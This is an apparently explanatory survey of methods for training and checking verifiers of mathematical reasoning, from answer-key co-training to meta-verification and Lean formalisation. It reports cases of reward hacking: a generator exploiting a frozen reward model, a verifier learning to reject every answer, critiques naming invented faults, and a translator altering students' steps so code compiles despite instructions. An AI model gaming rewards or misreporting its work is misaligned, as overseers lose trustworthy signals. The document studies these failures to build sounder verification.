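Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's verdicts on its own MATH500 answers from 30.3% to 81.7%. Part of this gain probably came from better formatting. The untrained model recognised 52.9% of correct answers and only 4.4% of wrong ones, which suggests that it often gave no usable verdict. After training it recognised 91.2% of correct answers and 65.8% of wrong ones, so it still missed about a third of its mistakes. It also got better at judging solutions from other sources, and its score on the mathematics part of RewardBench rose from 23.9 to 78.5.

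The generator gained less. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was 62.2%, compared with 61.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same answer key. Most of the benefit came from revision, which raised accuracy to 65.2%.

One ablation shows that true labels alone are not enough to keep the verifier accurate. In the standard version, each turn receives only its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later turns count towards earlier ones, the verifier learned to label every answer wrong. A "wrong" verdict triggers a second attempt, so the verifier was rewarded when that attempt succeeded, even if the verdict was mistaken.

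### Using the key only for correct examples

*Cooper* takes advantage of the checker's lopsided errors. In the sample above, 96% of the solutions that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected. Hong and colleagues therefore rely on the checker mainly to find correct solutions. For each problem, the system picks one accepted solution from the generator's current batch. An assistant model then rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker does not reject the result. The reward model *R* learns from the pair by minimising

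−log σ(*R*(correct) − *R*(altered)),

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two solutions score equally and 0.13 when the correct one scores two points higher.

The reward model receives the reference answer along with the response it judges, unlike the verifiers in *RL Tango* and *PAG*. It is in effect a more flexible answer checker, which the generator may learn to fool. With a frozen reward model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the generator, this happened around step 120. The training reward jumped to nearly 1, while accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. The frozen run's scores on five benchmarks average about 29%, down from about 55% before training. (The paper reports an average of 38.9%, which does not match the individual scores it lists.) When the reward model kept learning, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and the five-benchmark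 average reached 58.0%.

Rewarding the generator with Math-Verify alone gave 57.5%, so co-training made the learned reward usable but beat the plain checker by only half a point. The more important result for anyone monitoring a verifier is that the generator exploited the frozen reward model but not the updated one, even though the two scored almost the same on VerifyBench, a fixed test of answer checking. The frozen model scored 89.4%, and the updated one stayed near 89.7%.

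### Learning from a better-informed copy

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use a full reference solution for each known problem instead of just the answer. A model can often find a flaw it would otherwise miss by comparing the solution with a correct one. They therefore run two copies of the verifier on the generator's solutions, a teacher that sees the reference solution and a student that does not. Training moves the student's distribution over critiques towards the teacher's. The student also earns reward when its accept-or-reject verdict matches the answer key. At test time, the student works without reference solutions.

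They tested the verifier in a loop, with Qwen3-8B as the base model for both roles: the generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or returns a critique, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. On hard problems, which Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, the trained verifier raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. On problems Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, roughly double the result with an untrained verifier. The larger Qwen3-32B, without a verifier, scored 17.8% on the hard problems and 2.7% on the unsolved ones. On the hardest questions of a science benchmark, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with an untrained one.

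Next they froze the verifier and trained the generator inside the loop. Freezing is less dangerous here than in *Cooper* because the generator is rewarded only when its last solution matches the answer key. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the loop ends and the generator gets no reward. The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, but this training raised its first-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

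Most of that gain did not depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work instead. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism. Wu and Raghunathan ran the sequence once. They suggest repeating it, with the stronger generator supplying harder mistakes for the next verifier, but they did not test a version in which both models keep changing.

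### What decides whether mixing works

The four systems differ in what the key labels, where the wrong examples come from, and how often the verifier learns.

| System | What the known answer labels | Source of wrong solutions | Verifier updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Every sampled solution, and so the verdict on it | Current generator | One for every three generator updates |
| Jiang and colleagues | Every attempt and every verdict | The model's own current attempts | Every step, in the shared model |
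| Hong and colleagues | One correct solution per problem | An assistant model's alterations | Every step |
| Wu and Raghunathan | The verdict, with a reference solution to guide the critique | The generator, before its training in the loop | Before that training, then frozen |

**Fresh solutions.** *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of 15 models on 12 benchmarks, found that errors from weak generators are easier to detect. Solutions from an early checkpoint would therefore train the verifier mostly on easy errors. This fits the earlier finding in *$V_1$* that current solutions are better training data than old ones. *RLAnything* (2026) keeps its training data fresh by training both the policy and its reward model on each new trajectory.

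A well-made judge can stay reliable for a while without fresh data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge scored 25,600 answers from a changing generator that its calibration data had not covered. Its stated probabilities differed from actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a judge with a more standard readout of the same network. The first judge slightly underrated the generator throughout, and its scores showed no sign of inflation. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and the frozen reward model in *Cooper* also looked reliable at step 100.

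**Balance.** *RL Tango* weights each class by the inverse square root of its size to keep its verifier from rejecting everything. With 10 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as each wrong one, which moves the overall ratio from 1:9 to 1:3. *Cooper* always pairs one correct solution with one wrong one. A problem with no accepted solution produces no pair, so the verifier learns nothing from problems the generator never solves. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) rewards the model for scoring correct answers above wrong ones. This improved both generation and verification in all three domains tested, compared with rewarding each yes-or-no verdict.

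*RL Tango* updates the generator three times for every verifier update because the generator learns more slowly. This ratio is a practical rule, not the result of comparing different ratios. Published experiments mostly compare a frozen verifier with one that is updated regularly, so they show that updating can help, but not which schedule is best.

If the generator memorises the answers to the known-answer problems, nearly all its solutions to them will have the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The verifier can then earn full reward by accepting every solution to these problems, while the generator still makes mistakes on others. The verifier can also memorise the answers and judge solutions by recall.

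The risk of memorisation differs greatly between the systems. With a batch size of 256, *RL Tango* draws about 51,000 problems in its 200 generator updates, so it never uses most of its 455,000 problems. *Cooper* makes ten passes through 10,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions to each problem on every pass. Neither paper measures memorisation, but a large pool and few passes should reduce it. A developer could also reserve some known-answer problems for the verifier, sampling the generator's solutions to them but never training the generator on them. Wu and Raghunathan used the same problems for both models, but note that their method does not require this.

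### What a matching answer can hide

A solution to the divisor problem that computes 360 ÷ 15 = 24 gets the label "correct", although its reasoning is nonsense. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, includes a similar case where a flawed derivation reaches 4π by coincidence and a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts it.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) had annotators check the steps of solutions with correct final answers. They found errors in 3.5% of solutions to the school problems in GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Answer labels therefore penalise a verifier for checking carefully. On the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, a verifier that rejected every flawed argument would agree with the answer key only 48% of the time, while one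 that accepted any solution with the right answer would always agree.

A common way to get step labels from an answer key is to sample several continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer. This method has the same weakness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step gets credit when the model later corrects it. The paper uses a language model to detect these corrections, so the labels depend on a learned judge again.

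A verifier can earn its reward without following the argument. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains verifiers for images, warns that a model can score well on verdicts by guessing or relying on superficial patterns. A mathematical verifier can also solve the problem itself and compare answers. *Variation in Verification* found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at verifying solutions. This may be because they re-solve the problems, but greater skill at mathematics would also help a model follow an argument. Re-solving stops working when a problem is too hard for the verifier to solve.

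*RL Tango* includes a sample judgment with a correct verdict but a faulty critique. The problem asks how many integers *n* make a certain expression a real number. The correct count is 901, and the generator answered 1,000. The verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its own count was 899 because it dismissed the valid case *n* = 1 and overlooked *n* = 100. The judgment still receives the full reward for correctness.

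Experiments that separate verdicts from critiques have had mixed results. In *RL Tango*, step judgments improved under verdict-only reward, at least on the toy task. But Wu and Raghunathan found that training a verifier on verdicts alone brought only marginal gains in their revision loop. To isolate the effect of critiques, they also ran the loop with true verdicts from the answer key. On the hard problems, critiques from an untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a stock message that the solution seemed incorrect, and critiques from their trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Good critiques can therefore improve accuracy beyond what good verdicts achieve, but a reward for verdicts does not train critiques directly.

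*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) measured how well a model identified incorrect sentences and incorrect answers during reinforcement learning. In two of the three trained versions, including one rewarded only for correctness, the model grew steadily worse at identifying incorrect sentences. Its detection of incorrect answers hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only answer-level results would have missed the decline. The third version, which had an extra reward for labelling incorrect sentences correctly, improved at the sentence level. *OPV* (2025) reports a similar gap in existing models. Most long-reasoning models scored above 90 at detecting that a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but most open-source ones were poor at locating errors. The paper suggests, but does not test, that training only on checkable outcomes may be the cause.

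*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes a design that keeps the equation fixed and changes the worked solution, so solving the equation again doesn't help the verifier judge one derivation against another. Running such a test before and after co-training on answer labels would show whether the verifier had become better at checking arguments or only at recognising answers.

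## Who checks the verifier's critiques?

A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can earn full reward while naming faults that do not exist.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often current models reject an invalid proof without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. They collected 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, and experts marked the errors in each. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, the figure dropped to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Across eleven models, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

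Invented faults do practical harm, because a generator that revises its proof in response to one may damage a sound step.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

Shao and colleagues designed DeepSeekMath-V2 to close this loophole. They gathered 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website that archives mathematics contests, and favoured olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. A general reasoning model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to generally sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or a critical gap.

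The first version of the verifier learned from these scores alone. Its reward was *R*format · *R*score, where *R*format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and

*R*score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Here *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's. Nothing in this reward depends on the faults that the critique names.

Mathematicians next graded a set of the verifier's critiques, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique. Its instructions are to give 0 if every fault in the critique is invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real. A critique whose faults are all real still gets only 0.5 if its score does not fit them. With this grade as *R*meta, the verifier's reward became

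*R*V = *R*format · *R*score · *R*meta.

The terms are multiplied, so a correct score no longer makes up for bad reasons. Suppose the problem is to prove that any number with an odd number of divisors is a perfect square. The proof consists of checking every number up to 25 and claiming that the pattern always holds, so an expert gives it 0. The table shows the reward for four possible critiques, assuming each has the right format.

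| Faults named in the critique | Verifier's score | *R*score | *R*meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking examples does not prove the general claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The proof miscounts the divisors of 16 (it does not) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without *R*meta, the first three critiques would all earn 1. In the last row, *R*meta is 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to pass any critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score term penalises a missed fault, and it does so weakly when the proof deserves 0.5. A verifier that cannot locate the fault in such a proof does better to approve it than to guess, because reporting no faults and scoring the proof 1 earns 0.5, while giving the right score but inventing a fault earns 0.

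After training with the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores were as accurate as before. This is weak evidence that the critiques improved, because the meta-verifier that supplied the training reward also graded them. A verifier that had learned to make invented faults sound plausible might also have received higher grades. Shao and colleagues do not report expert grades for critiques from before and after the change.

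Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then compared both with expert verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding the reasons lowered the false-accept rate from 32.7% to 27.9%, but that is a difference of fewer than five proofs. The false-reject rate barely changed, at about 34%. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier, because it compared each critique with an expert's annotation of the same proof. It could therefore penalise missed faults as well as invented ones, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. That design requires an expert annotation for every training proof, whereas Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier can grade critiques of proofs that no expert has read.

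### Rewarding the generator for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues observed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of its reward. The generator writes a proof *Y* and then a self-analysis *Z*, which ends in a score *s*′. The verifier gives the proof a score *s*, and the reward is

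*R* = *R*format · (0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · *R*score(*s*′, *s*) · *R*meta(*Z*)).

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 when its self-analysis identifies the real faults and also scores the proof 0, but nothing when it rates the proof as correct. If the verifier scores the proof 0.5, the total reward is 0.62 with an accurate self-analysis and 0.50 with one that wrongly rates the proof as perfect. The generator receives the full reward only if the verifier scores the proof 1 and the self-analysis matches.

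Every quantity in this formula except the format check comes from a learned judge. If the verifier passes a wrong proof, the generator gets a reward of 1 for writing it and reporting no faults. The expert grades influence the generator only through what the verifier learned from them.

It is unclear whether the self-analysis term helps. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely followed this reward design but dropped the term, setting the weights to 1 and 0. The resulting system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal threshold. Neither paper compares training with and without the term.

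### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find and experts need longer to label each proof. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier to help, showing annotators several critiques of each proof. They then automated the labelling with this rule:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
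3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The paper does not give values for *n*, *m* and *k*, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2. Suppose five analyses find no fault, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If at least three of five meta-verifications support each of the two analyses that gave 0, the label is 0, even though most analyses found no fault. If only one of those two has that support, the system discards the proof or asks an expert. If none of the three critical analyses has it, the label is 1.

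The number of analyses matters a lot for subtle faults. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the fault in a proof, and the meta-verifier never makes a mistake. With eight analyses, the chance that none finds the fault is 43%, in which case the flawed proof gets the label 1. The chance that exactly one finds it, which is too few for a label, is 38%. The chance that two or more find it, which gives the proof a correct label, is only 19%. With 64 analyses, the chance of a correct label rises to 99%.

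In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgment, but they give no sample size, agreement rate or breakdown of the errors, and the appendices contain only prompts.

A single agreement rate could also be misleading. If 900 of 1,000 new proofs are flawed, and the rule catches 850 of those and labels the remaining 150 proofs correct, it agrees with experts 95% of the time. But 50 of the 150 proofs labelled correct are flawed, and the verifier would learn to accept them. An expert check should therefore report a separate error rate for proofs labelled correct, using a large enough sample of them to estimate it.

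The best outside evidence comes from the final competition tests. The system ran a long search for each proof and stopped early only if the proof passed all 64 of the system's own checks. Experts judged that it fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests, and its proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 checks. This supports the verifier's judgment on those problems, but it does not measure how accurate the training labels were.

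### How many objections should it take to reject a proof?

A majority vote is a poor way to find errors that most checks miss. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds a fault. To compare the two rules, suppose each check independently has a 30% chance of finding the fault in a flawed proof and a 2% chance of wrongly reporting one in a sound proof. Suppose also that a meta-verifier confirms 90% of the real faults reported and removes 80% of the false ones.

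| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 70% | 2% |
| Reject if at least five of eight checks object | 94% | Almost none |
| Reject if any of eight checks objects | 6% | 15% |
| Reject if any of eight objections is confirmed | 8% | 3% |

The vote catches fewer flaws than a single check, because five checks must find a fault that each usually misses. The last row shows that meta-verification can remove most of the false rejections while adding a few false acceptances.

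Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Extra votes hardly changed performance, while a rule that rejected a proof if any check found an error kept improving as they added checks. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With three levels, it makes at most seven checks. On 300 olympiad solutions, this lowered GPT-5-mini's false-accept rate from roughly 32% to 16% and raised its false-reject rate from 8% to 14%.

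Some of those apparent false rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues read a sample of proofs that a verifier had rejected but the benchmark labelled correct. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together, 27 of 50 objections identified a critical error that the original annotators had missed, and only eight were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Meta-verification is therefore most useful when the verifier is weak. With a strong verifier, rejecting every proof that draws an objection may discard few sound ones.

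A strict acceptance rule rejects more correct proofs when the proofs are difficult. Moshkov and colleagues accept a proof during search only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions of their model, give it full marks. They tested this rule on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones. A jury of three models from other companies supplied the correct labels. The rule accepted 1.1% of incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of correct ones. With two dissenting judgments allowed, it accepted 17.0% of incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of correct ones.

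Moshkov and colleagues prefer the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a falsely rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted. The trade-off is different when the verdict is a training reward. If the verifier rejects nearly all of a generator's correct proofs, the generator has little to learn from, especially on hard problems, where it writes few correct proofs.

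Other systems still use majority votes. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judgments pass it. If each judgment independently had only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, this rule would accept 78% of flawed proofs, so the rule needs judgments that are much more reliable than that. Before the vote, the benchmark also compares the results that a proof cites with the original statements in earlier work, which voting cannot replace.

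### Faults that no check finds

The case for meta-verification is that confirming a named fault is easier than finding one. A reader told that line 12 divides by zero needs to examine only that line instead of the whole proof. Shao and colleagues add that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification, though they give no figures.

That advantage disappears when the verifier reports no fault, because the meta-verifier then has nothing specific to examine. A missed fault is found only if another analysis catches it. Drawing more analyses helps if each has some chance of finding the fault, but not if they all share a blind spot. Suppose 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, and each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the error in any other flawed proof. Eight analyses would catch 54% of all flawed proofs, and 64 would catch nearly 95%, which is the most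 that any number of analyses could catch.

Moshkov and colleagues found such an error. Their panel accepted 25 proofs on the development problems, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of them. Of the other two, one lost a point for a minor formality, and one received 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument. An explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

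Using judges from different companies does not remove the problem. At the IMO, both the Nemotron verifier and the outside jury estimated the system's score at about 32 points, but the official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from two problems that both sets of models graded too generously. The difference is small, but it means the 1.1% false-accept rate may be an underestimate, because the same jury supplied the labels treated as correct in that test.

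Using different judges helps when they make different errors. Of eight incorrect proofs that one trained version of Nemotron accepted, the other trained version rejected six. The original model, before either kind of specialised training, rejected only two. A developer choosing a second judge should measure how many of the first judge's false acceptances it rejects, as well as its overall accuracy.

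The kinds of errors that verifiers miss may explain why their blind spots persist. When Kong and colleagues classified the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted, 66% contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps or circular arguments, and 22% had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Finding these errors often requires following the whole argument. GPT-5.5 made relatively few of them in its own proofs, so a model that avoids an error when writing proofs may still miss it when checking them.

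The meta-verifier could also look for missed faults. *ScalePRM* (2025) does this without ground truth. A model reviews the verifier's analysis of every step, including any errors the verifier missed, and the system merges the review into a revised analysis. This may catch more faults, but the reviewer now has to repeat the verifier's job, so the argument that its task is easier no longer applies.

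### Where the chain of checkers ends

A meta-verifier is also a learned model, so its judgments need checking too. A third model that graded the meta-verifier would need checking in turn. Shao and colleagues' design stops after two levels because human experts supplied the training labels for both, scoring proofs and grading critiques. The external ground truth comes from these labels rather than from the meta-verifier.

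This is a good answer when the models judge material similar to what the experts graded, but it weakens as training continues. The experts graded critiques from the initial verifier, and later generators write different proofs with subtler errors. The models also stop being separate, because Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier to do meta-verification as well and started each round's generator from that round's verifier. From the second round, the verifier itself started from a checkpoint that combined proof-writing and verification skills. The model that writes a proof, the one that judges it and the one that checks the judgment may therefore share a misconception.

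The labels in the later open system are far removed from their original source. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Nemotron on 236,360 verification examples and 52,016 meta-verification examples, all synthetic. Models trained this way may be good judges, but their agreement with the models that produced the examples is weak evidence that either is right.

Expert labels also contain mistakes, as the 27 overlooked errors in Huang and colleagues' sample show. These cases suggest that mathematicians can settle a dispute by checking the specific error a critique points to, and can correct the label without having to trust the model that found the error.

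*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) turns this idea into a rule. A critique must come with a *witness*, evidence that lets a verifier with a limited budget check the claim. The witness might be a counterexample, a violated constraint, a failing test or a contradiction. For the divisor problem, a good witness against the answer 6 is the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8. The verifier can confirm with seven divisions that 360 has more than six divisors, without needing the right answer, 24.

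Witnesses shorten the chain because the final check can be small enough for a person or a simple program. Formal proofs go further by letting a program check every step. But some objections have no simple witness. If a critique points to an unproved claim, for example, the checker still has to decide whether the proof needed to justify it. And a solution with no valid critiques against it may still be wrong, since the critic may have missed the fault.

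### Testing critiques by their consequences

A critique should help the generator fix its mistake, so a developer could reward the verifier whenever the revised solution is correct. One advantage is that nobody has to grade the critique itself. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, better critiques led to more successful revisions even when every verdict was correct, which suggests that revision success is a useful measure of critique quality.

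Rewarding a verifier for successful repairs, though, also gives it credit for repairs that its critique did not cause. Suppose a generator corrects 30% of its wrong solutions when told only to try again, and 38% when given a critique. Most of the successful repairs would have happened anyway, and a verifier rewarded for all of them could learn to object to everything. Jiang and colleagues' verifier did much the same when it shared in the reward for second attempts. Subtracting the success rate of a generic message would remove much of this incentive, but the developer would still need a way to tell whether the repair worked, which for proofs again means trusting a verifier or an expert.

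Kong and colleagues use repair for a safer purpose, adding sound proofs to a training set that had consisted mostly of flawed ones. Models fixed flawed proofs using experts' suggested corrections, and two strong models then checked the results. This added about 1,200 sound proofs. The verifier's false-reject rate fell from 43.2% to 18.6%, while its false-accept rate rose from 20.2% to 23.0%.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check the critic's claim directly. In one task, the generator writes a short biography and the critic picks the one fact most likely to be false. An outside validator then looks the fact up. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The reasoning is that a biography is fully accurate only if its most doubtful fact is true, so a good critic makes it unnecessary to check every statement.

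The critic could exploit the reward by attributing a false claim to a biography that does not contain it. The validator therefore confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites before checking the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns this reward only by identifying a real fault, whereas the product reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 can also reward it for approving an output.

When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 checks. Over three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, *RLAC* averaged 83.1% and the exhaustive method 79.3%, so the advantage does not depend on one lucky run.

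Wu and colleagues also tested a frozen critic. Final accuracy on Qwen3-4B was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with the trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the biographies contained fewer correct facts (about 18 instead of 22) because the generator had become more accurate by writing less. In a programming version of the task, the critic proposes a test that the code should fail. The share of tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% with a critic that kept training.

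The validator limits what the critic can learn, because it can check whether a birthplace is wrong but not whether a biography leaves out the most important event in someone's life. For programs, the expected output of each test comes from another model's reference solution, which may itself contain errors. Training still depends on the validator's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random labels, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below Qwen3-4B's 61.9% before training.

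## What can proof assistants anchor?

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it mechanically. Lean, a common choice in AI research, relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules. A language model can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the result. Lean lets an author leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or assume extra axioms, but a simple search exposes both.

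The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 249-page document with ten mathematical results, each accompanied by a formal proof that a machine can re-check (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). The kernel can check those proofs, but a reader still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the document.

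### From a written proof to a training label

A developer who wants to use Lean to train a natural-language verifier needs four steps.

1. Translate the theorem's statement into Lean.
2. Translate the written argument, or have a model build a formal proof of its own.
3. Run the kernel on the result.
4. Give the written proof the label 1 if the formal proof passes, and reward the verifier for agreeing.

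Only the third step is fully reliable. Language models usually do the first two, which are together called autoformalisation. Training cannot change the kernel, but the translator is a learned model. If the generator also does the translating, or if the translator trains alongside it, part of the anchor can drift with the generator and verifier.

### When the statement changes in translation

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the first leak with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) One mistranslation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. The formal statement is then false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur, so a correct written proof of the theorem will never get a formal counterpart.

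Another mistranslation swaps the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*." The theorem states that there is a single point *x* whose value is at least as large as the value at every other point *y*. The swapped version states only that for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as large, and choosing *x* = *y* proves it immediately. The kernel accepts this proof, so any written argument for the real theorem gets the label 1, however bad it is.

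Careful people make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalised 50 statements by hand, reviewed them, and then ran several AI audits. The audits found mistakes in 11 formalisations. They also found seven other theorems that were false as published because the paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. Automatic translation has a similar problem. For each of three methods, *FormalEvolve* (2026) manually audited 50 statements that an AI judge had approved and found 42 or 43 of them faithful.

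A second audit can catch some of these errors. *Fyan* (2026) found Lean statements that omitted a necessary condition and were false, although earlier labels had marked them as consistent with their source. It also notes that a false alarm only leads to another round of translation. A missed mistranslation is worse for a verifier because it becomes a wrong training label. If the mistake is in a shared definition or an early theorem, it can affect many labels. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example of a result meant for both real and complex vector spaces, but translated only for the complex case. This would make later theorems that depend on it unusable.

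### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Even with a faithful statement, the label can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use this theorem:

If *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

Their flawed proof claims that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative for *x* ≥ −1. Both claims are false. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the claimed product equals −1, and *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is nonnegative for *x* ≥ −1 because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least 0.

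Bastounis and colleagues gave the flawed argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version that compiles, meaning Lean accepts it without errors. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, its translation is faithful, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. But the flawed written argument gets the label 1, so a verifier that correctly rejects it loses reward.

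This kind of repair is likely whenever a system keeps revising a translation until it compiles, because a faithful translation of a false step never compiles. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, or nearly one in five. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system had corrected it to make the code compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

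If all 22 of those translations led to a label of 1, the labels would have a false-accept rate of 19%. The errors would also be systematic, because they would be more common for slips that are easy to repair in translation. Training a generator on such labels would do little to discourage those slips.

One remedy is to translate each step as a separate claim and forbid the translator from repairing errors. The first step of the flawed proof becomes "for every *x*, *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²", which Lean can disprove by setting *x* = 0. A developer would still need to know how often the translator repairs errors anyway. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests this with reasoning steps that people have marked as valid. It alters each step in a way that probably makes the step invalid, translates both versions, and tries to prove them. A faithful translator should produce a provable claim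 from the original and an unprovable one from the altered version.

The same mismatch appears in research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. An estimate for pressure also has a different bound and a different proof in Lean.

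These differences do not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no such claim. Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code therefore supports labeling the theorem "true" but not labeling the paper "sound". Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers arbitrarily ambiguous text, so it does not predict how often translators fail on ordinary proofs.

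### What a failed formalisation shows

When the system finds no formal proof, the written proof may be wrong, the statement may have changed in translation, or the model may be too weak to fill in details that a mathematician would skip. Suppose 600 of 1,000 written proofs are sound, and the system finds formal proofs for 300 of the sound ones and 80 of the 400 flawed ones. In those 80 cases, it either repairs the written proof or proves the theorem another way.

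| Result | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formalisation | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Formal proof found | 300 | 80 | 79% |
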